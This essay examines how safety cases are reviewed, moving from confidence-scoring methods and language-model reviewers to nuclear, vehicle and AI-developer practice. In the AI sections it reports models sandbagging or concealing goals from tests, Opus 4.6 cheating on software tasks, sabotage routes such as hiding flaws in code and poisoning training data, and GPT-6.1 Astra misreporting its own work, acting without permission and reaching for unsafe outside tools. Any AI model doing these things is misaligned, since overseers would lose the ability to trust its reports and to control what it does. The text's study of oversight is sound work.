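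Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies in the three industrial safety cases they reviewed. Sixteen involved the wrong reasons for a claim, and ten involved ambiguous wording. According to Graydon, none was strictly a flaw in logical form. A developer could also add a bad inference rule to the formal argument, such as "reviewed code that passes its unit tests will meet its deadlines", and the program checking the argument would accept it.

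Writing a safety case in formal logic also reduces the number of people who can object to it, because managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors often cannot read the notation. Some of them know things about the system that the logicians do not. Rushby argues that a program could do the mechanical part of a review, leaving experts more time for questions that need judgement. A reviewer could also delete an assumption and see which conclusions fail. He acknowledges that the benefit is still a hypothesis. Graydon proposes experiments to test it, since nobody knows how often human reviewers miss flaws in an argument's logical form.

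### Calculating a confidence score

Two reviewers who both write "fairly confident" may mean different things. Many researchers have therefore proposed calculating a number for confidence from the argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, looked for implausible results from 12 such techniques, mostly by altering the inventors' examples, and found them for nine. Of the other three, two had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third had an example that did not suit this kind of test.

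One of the nine, by Ayoub and colleagues, divides opinion about a piece of evidence into three parts that add up to 1: how far it is sufficient, how far it is insufficient, and how uncertain the assessor is. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. Mathematical proofs supported the claim that engineers had eliminated 20 of them, and other evidence supported the claim that the last was rare enough. The table gives the results for the top claim, that the engineers had dealt with every hazard:

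| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| The evidence for one hazard collapses | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The same, with 19 of the other hazards listed as one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

In the second version, the sufficiency of the evidence for one hazard falls from 0.80 to 0.05, which makes that evidence almost worthless. The result for the top claim falls by only 1/21 as much (0.036), so the argument still counts as acceptable. The third version describes the same system and evidence but lists 19 hazards as one, and the argument is now unacceptable. Engineers have a good deal of freedom in how finely they divide hazards, so two reviewers who agreed on every fact could reach opposite verdicts.

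Another technique gives 90.0% confidence that a system is safe if the assessor is 99.9% sure that the engineers identified every hazard. If the assessor is only 0.1% sure, the technique still gives 86.4%.

Proponents of calculation argue that it should do better than unaided judgement because people reason badly about long chains of uncertain evidence. Cyra and Górski, who invented one of the nine techniques, tested it with 31 master's students, who judged arguments on a five-point scale. When students judged the same argument twice, their two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. The technique's answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 points, so it predicted their judgements almost as well as they could repeat them. But Cyra and Górski had set up the technique using the same students' answers, and those answers may have been wrong.

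A proponent could also reply that the counter-examples are extreme and that the techniques work well on ordinary arguments. Graydon and Holloway accept that this is possible but want experiments to show it. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is to check the logic first, so the second version in the table would fail immediately because of the unresolved doubt about one hazard. The rule prevents the worst results, but a score calculated afterwards could still depend on how someone divided the hazards.

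A score that every reviewer could reproduce might still be worthless. Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues asked four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review four published assurance cases. The models applied the four steps of the Goal Structuring Notation standard one at a time, and rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Some prompts only described the step, others added detailed instructions, and a third set also included an example of a finished review. With five runs of each combination, the models produced 960 reviews.

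The models agreed on individual cases about as often as they would have by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was between −0.16 and 0.15, and detailed instructions made little difference. The models' average ratings were fairly similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75, but averages can match even when ratings of individual cases differ.

One of the researchers then scored all the reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, from 1 (best) to 5. Detailed instructions helped every model. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 with both instructions and an example, compared with 2.92 with neither. It flagged, for instance, an unsupported claim in an infusion pump's safety case that overinfusion had been dealt with.

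All four models sometimes made things up or missed unfinished parts of an argument. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged two claims with the same label as lacking evidence, although one of them had it. The models also flagged cited documents that the researchers had not supplied, which doesn't help a developer who already has those documents.

Newer models may not make these particular mistakes, but a more lasting problem is that nobody had a list of the real flaws in the four cases. Without that list, one person's scores can show which reviews looked good, but not how many flaws the models missed.

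Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier (a program that learns to sort items into categories) on the two experts' ratings of AI-generated defeaters. It predicted how specifically a defeater stated the flaw and the reason it mattered. The researchers trained it on 74 defeaters that the experts had mostly rated alike and tested it on 92 that the experts had mostly rated differently. They report an average F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, of 0.84, and conclude that the classifier reduces subjectivity.

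The score overstates how well the classifier agrees with the experts. In the test set, both experts always rated these two parts of a defeater 1 (generic) or 2 (specific). The score appears to count a match with either expert as correct, so when they disagree, both 1 and 2 are correct. A program that always answered 2 would have matched at least one expert on 171 of the 184 ratings, and the classifier answered 2 on 169 of them. Its kappa with each expert separately was between −0.09 and 0.34.

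The classifier mostly agreed better with each expert than the experts agreed with each other, but this was easy to achieve, since the defeaters were chosen mainly because the experts disagreed about them. A program that always answered 2 would have a kappa of 0 with each expert, which is higher than the experts' kappa with each other in three of the four comparisons. It would be better to train the classifier on what the two systems' developers decided about which defeaters were justified.

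Several runs of one model can agree with each other more than human reviewers do and still miss more flaws. Suppose a model notices the same half of the flaws in a safety case every time and misses the rest. Two runs will agree about every flaw, for a kappa of 1, and together miss 50% of them. If two people each have an even chance of noticing any flaw, independently of each other, they will agree about only half of the flaws on average, for a kappa of 0, but together they will miss just 25%.

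Copies of the same language model vary from run to run, and models from different companies may have different weaknesses. But if a Delphi panel of models converges on one estimate, the models may share a blind spot. Researchers could check for this by giving the panel safety cases with known flaws, as Basili and Selby did with programs.

### Which differences to remove

The remedies with the smallest drawbacks define the question before anyone reads the case. For example, the hospital can state which wards, which staff and which version of the assistant the case covers, and how many dangerous drafts a year it would accept. Giving the ammonia teams the same pipe lengths and hours of use brought some of their estimates much closer together. Automatic checks of an argument's form and standard cards for defeaters also have small drawbacks, as long as everyone can still read the argument and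 raise doubts that fit no category.

Combining reviewers' answers afterwards is riskier. Reviewers in a meeting can drop a correct finding, an average can hide one uncontrolled hazard among 20 controlled ones, and copies of one model can all accept a flawed case. When this happens, the hospital gets a clearer verdict that omits an important doubt. A shared checklist can have the same effect earlier, because every reviewer looks in the same places.

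Reviewers should still read the case separately, each with a different task. The hospital could ask a pharmacist to trace how a wrong dose might reach a patient, a statistician to examine the 300 tests, and a third reviewer to check each step of the argument. They would write down their findings, then meet to decide which were mistaken. A doubt that only one of them raised would stay open until someone answered it.

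## How regulators and AI developers combine the two

Once the hospital has its test record and its reviewers' list of doubts, someone still has to decide whether to deploy the assistant. Nuclear and vehicle regulators already have procedures for combining the two kinds of evidence. AI developers are still writing theirs, and they mostly judge their own safety cases.

### Nuclear protection systems

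In Britain the operator of a nuclear plant writes the safety case and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses it. Software that shuts down a reactor is hard to assess because it fails from design mistakes rather than wear, so engineers cannot estimate its failure rate from data on ageing parts. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) therefore required both production excellence and independent confidence-building for such software. Both terms were already keywords in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), an early issue of a guide for British nuclear inspectors.

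To establish production excellence, the operator must show that the supplier followed accepted standards from the specification to the installed system, managed quality properly and tested every function. For confidence-building, a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software and how it was made, and judges whether the supplier's tests were adequate. The team may also use statistical testing, giving the system a long random series of realistic demands and counting the failures. A reactor protection system suits this testing because it does one thing and engineers know the right response to each demand.

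An operator has to meet both requirements. If inspectors find a weakness in the supplier's work, the operator must add measures that address that weakness. If the supplier changed a requirement without recording why, for example, another 10,000 random trials would not help much, because the testers would assume that the changed requirement was correct. Someone would have to establish what the plant needs.

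It is less clear how much a good result in confidence-building should change the reliability figure in the safety case. A research report for ONR recommends new guidance on this. Experts disagreed about a similar figure at Sizewell B.

### Automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without the driver's constant attention. National authorities approve each type of vehicle, with help from testing organisations.

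The manufacturer has to explain how the system works, which hazards it considered and why the remaining risk is reasonable. The authority audits these documents and the way the manufacturer manages safety. Testers try the car on a track, for instance by having another vehicle cut in front of it, and then in ordinary traffic. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor safety incidents and report the critical ones.

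The road test helps assessors understand how the system behaves in its real environment, so they can decide which documents to examine more closely and what else to test. An assessor who saw the car hesitate at roadworks could ask where in the documents the manufacturer had analysed roadworks. The test is far too short to measure the rate of fatal crashes.

A broader draft UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general. A manufacturer would need an explicit safety case, an audit of its safety management, track and road tests, and monitoring in use. The system would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote in June. Regulation No. 157 took about seven months from adoption to entry into force, so on the same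 timetable the new one would take effect in early 2027.

### Google DeepMind's safety-case reviews

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind uses tests to decide when a model needs a safety case. The framework defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards, for example by giving substantial help with cyberattacks. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company writes a safety case to show that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and reviews the case before releasing the model. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for AI research.

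Requiring a safety case only when tests find a dangerous ability saves effort on less capable models, but it makes the review depend on the tests. If testers fail to bring out a dangerous ability, or the model is sandbagging, nobody has to write the case, and the reviewers who might have questioned the tests never see them. By contrast, British nuclear operators have to justify any software that a reactor's safety depends on, however well it does in tests.

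DeepMind partly fills this gap in its safety case on scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it argues that the model lacks dangerous abilities and explains which tests support that claim. But an outside team produced the detailed public review of that case in 2026, long after the model's release, and the review had no formal role in DeepMind's deployment decision.

### OpenAI's dissent reports and stage reviews

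OpenAI set out a stricter procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, about two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue training any frontier model with reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

In the process described by Bu Shuqing (2026) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team writes a case covering the model's alignment, containment and behaviour monitoring. Someone outside the team then looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the training run.

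The dissent report is a small counter-case. Assigning someone to disagree helps reduce confirmation bias, and requiring the team to respond makes a good objection less likely to be overlooked. However, the dissenter works for the same company and has no veto.

OpenAI also plans for premises that turn out to be false after approval. If someone finds a new security hole that could invalidate a safety case, the company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run.

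As The Indian Express points out, these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers the later stages. A model starts in research, where OpenAI trains and tests it in isolation. It can then move to internal deployment, where staff use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment. It needs a safety review before each move.

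The evidence that matters most changes as a model moves from training to wider use. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet know how well aligned the model is. Once more people use the model, its alignment and the controls around it become more important. The safety case has to change too, because a premise such as "the model cannot reach the internet" might be true during training and false a month later.

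The training veto is stronger than the rule OpenAI had published for deployment. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. No single adviser can stop a release by objecting. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

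OpenAI has also brought in outsiders. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the task of one of them, Apollo Research. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
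- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Apollo's assignment combines testing with logical analysis. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, clean tests and a clean record of internal use would both be weaker evidence. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

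### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions it takes on its own. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model putting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models.

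METR judged separately whether Anthropic's reasoning was rigorous and whether the claim was right. It gave these verdicts on the four general claims behind the argument:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
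| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

METR could easily agree that the assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. But this would be weak evidence that the model had none if it could hide them, and METR was uncertain whether it could. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected models could recognise as tests.

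In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of software tasks. This made METR think that Anthropic's assessment could have missed other kinds of misbehaviour, though the cheating does not show that the model has a dangerous long-term goal.

The weakest evidence concerned what Opus 4.6 could do without help. Anthropic had relied mainly on a staff survey in which none of 16 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with three months' work on its tools. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR could not tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on them. Even without that problem, 16 people are too few, because none out of 16 in a random sample would still be consistent with about 17% of staff holding the opposite view.

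Despite these objections, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence made up for some of the weakness in the argument, but Anthropic could only get it by releasing the model first. A few weeks without a major incident are also much better evidence about common failures than about a rare catastrophe.

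The review improved the case. METR sent Anthropic a draft in February, Anthropic revised its report, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. Information that Anthropic shared only in private resolved some other doubts. In one exchange, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably exaggerated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

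METR's later reviews were more critical about the risk from automated research, in which AI takes over scientific work, including the development of new AI. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that the risk of this leading to catastrophe was very low. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This conclusion was about the report's argument, so the risk could still have been very low.

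In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a commentary written the day after. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before, because models were doing so well on its best task-based tests that the scores no longer showed the limits of what they could do.

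METR had different levels of access for its reviews of misalignment and automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their review relatively lightweight. METR had extensive access to private data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. In that review, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

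A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With an interval that wide, two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that after reading the study and Anthropic's safety policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

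Outsiders could not check much of this. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently, and readers cannot tell whether one would have. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

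### Why OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview about the decision with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. It was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

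Tests were enough to justify holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can hold a model back on good evidence of one serious fault, but to release it, the company has to argue that no serious fault remains. The tests could have been misleading, for example if the model misbehaved because it treated the scenarios as unreal. In that case, the company would only have delayed a model it could have released.

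A review of the argument would have been more useful for the decisions that came before and after. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which people were already using, but a new model can match the old one and still not be safe enough. A reviewer could have asked how much deception OpenAI would accept in any model, and whether GPT-6 Astra met that standard.

A reviewer could also have asked what went wrong in training. If OpenAI had rewarded the model for finishing tasks and given it no reason to stop and ask, other OpenAI models trained the same way might have the same fault, even if their test results looked better.

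OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base model, which makes the next set of test results harder to interpret. Suppose a model that still has the fault has a 10% chance of passing the tests. If OpenAI retrained the model five times without curing the fault, and each attempt had the same independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one version passed would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. That version's results would look like those of a model without the fault. In the March review, METR recommended that Anthropic reserve some methods of assessing alignment for testing and never use them to improve a model. A reviewer could check whether OpenAI had done the same, and how many versions had failed before one passed.

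### Three ways to reach a decision

In the nuclear and vehicle procedures, a developer has to satisfy every requirement. Suppose tests and a review would each pass 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If a system has to pass both, 81% of safe systems and 4% of unsafe ones are approved. If passing either is enough, those figures rise to 99% and 36%. The stricter rule makes sense when releasing an unsafe system is far worse than delaying a safe one.

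Another option is to let strong evidence of one kind offset weak evidence of the other. METR did this in March when it drew some confidence from the weeks of public use. The likelihood ratios used earlier show how this can work. Suppose the hospital starts with even odds that its assistant is safe, the clean tests have a ratio of 20, and the reviewers' doubts have a ratio of one quarter. Multiplying these gives odds of 5 to 1, or an 83% probability, that the assistant is safe.

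But the strong evidence has to address the reviewers' doubt. If they are worried about premature babies and no test question covered them, the tests have a ratio of 1 on that point. The odds that the assistant is safe for premature babies are then 1 to 4, or 20%, which a good overall score would hide. The nuclear rule that extra measures must address the specific weakness prevents reviewers from relying on the overall score in such a case.

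OpenAI's guidelines for training let any senior reviewer stop a run. If three independent reviewers would each pass a borderline case with probability 0.8, all three pass it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. A case that each reviewer would probably accept therefore has only about an even chance of approval. The table compares this rule with a single reviewer and with a majority vote:

| Chance that each reviewer passes the case | One reviewer decides | Two of three must agree | Any of three can veto |
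|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (a sound case) | 95% | 99% | 86% |
| 0.8 (a borderline case) | 80% | 90% | 51% |
| 0.3 (a weak case) | 30% | 22% | 3% |

The veto stops nearly all weak cases but also blocks about one sound case in seven. The result also depends heavily on the strictest reviewer. If one of the three has a 20% chance of passing the borderline case instead of 80%, the case's chance of approval falls from 51% to 13%. If the company instead replaces one of the original reviewers with someone who approves everything, that chance rises from 51% to 64%.

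Reviewers in the same company are unlikely to be independent. If all three always reached the same verdict, the borderline case would pass 80% of the time, and two of the vetoes would add nothing. Mowshowitz would like OpenAI's board and some of its technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that the vetoes are not all held at one level of management. Frequent releases also weaken a veto. If a company submits three borderline cases in a row, and each independently has a 51% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass.

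A veto is useful only if people feel free to use it. Around the time that OpenAI published its guidelines, it fired three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, which they dispute. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make the next person asked to write a dissent report hesitate.

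### Objections to safety cases for AI

Leveson objected that safety cases in general can give false assurance, and the Nimrod case is the standard example. With AI, an outside review can add to the problem if the public hears that METR agrees with Anthropic but not that METR was uncertain about a central claim. The companies METR reviews also decide how much access it gets, whereas bank examiners work under rigorous standards of independence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation.

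Some evidence suggests that METR can still be critical. In May it found that Anthropic had not supported its conclusion about automated research, and in November it questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. Anthropic could have vetoed the March review, but it had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not veto them. Its separate verdicts on each claim also let readers see which parts of the case are weak, which a single overall rating would not. Those verdicts are less useful to outsiders when the company redacts the evidence behind them.

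Another objection is that AI is too unlike nuclear power or aviation for the method to transfer. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Engineers can specify a reactor protection system's one job in advance, whereas a general-purpose model does thousands of jobs and has some abilities its developers did not expect. Such a model also has no simple backup like the one at Sizewell B.

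Supporters of safety cases can answer that British engineers began demanding explicit arguments because computers did not fit their existing methods. If developers understand a system poorly, they can make a narrower claim about it. A hospital might defend using an assistant that drafts advice on ten common drugs for adults, even if it could not defend using one that answers any medical question. This reply works well for restricted uses but is little help to a company that wants to release a model to everyone.

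David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks AI companies need the rigour of a nuclear plant. Robinson resigned and argued in October that OpenAI moves from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Mowshowitz doubts that even a full version of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because they work by listing risks, and a list cannot cover a danger that nobody thought of. But Mowshowitz thinks following them would be a great improvement on current practice.

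The most practical objection to review is that it takes longer than the gap between releases. METR's review of the case for Opus 4.6 took about three weeks and ended after the model was already public. The November study took four researchers 11 weeks, and Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take four months. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI released a new model every month, it would have released about four more by the time Apollo finished.

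Companies can save time by reusing a safety case. Anthropic listed the claims that would have to stay true for its assessment of Opus 4.6 to cover later models, so a reviewer of the next model could start with whatever had changed. METR mostly agreed with the list but wanted to add that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards. METR also thought the changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might be large enough that the older model's good behaviour gave little assurance about the newer one. Reuse works better for premises about the company, such as who can approve a release, than for premises about how a model behaves.

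Reviewers can also start before the product is finished. Apollo, for example, will examine training data and partly trained models. This is closer to established safety engineering, where the safety case begins with the design. It also lets reviewers request a test while the developer can still easily run it.

If the review is unfinished when the model is ready, the company can delay the release. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. Nuclear operators accept such delays because they cannot start a reactor without the regulator's permission. AI developers set their own deadlines, so a slow review delays a release only if the company decides to wait.
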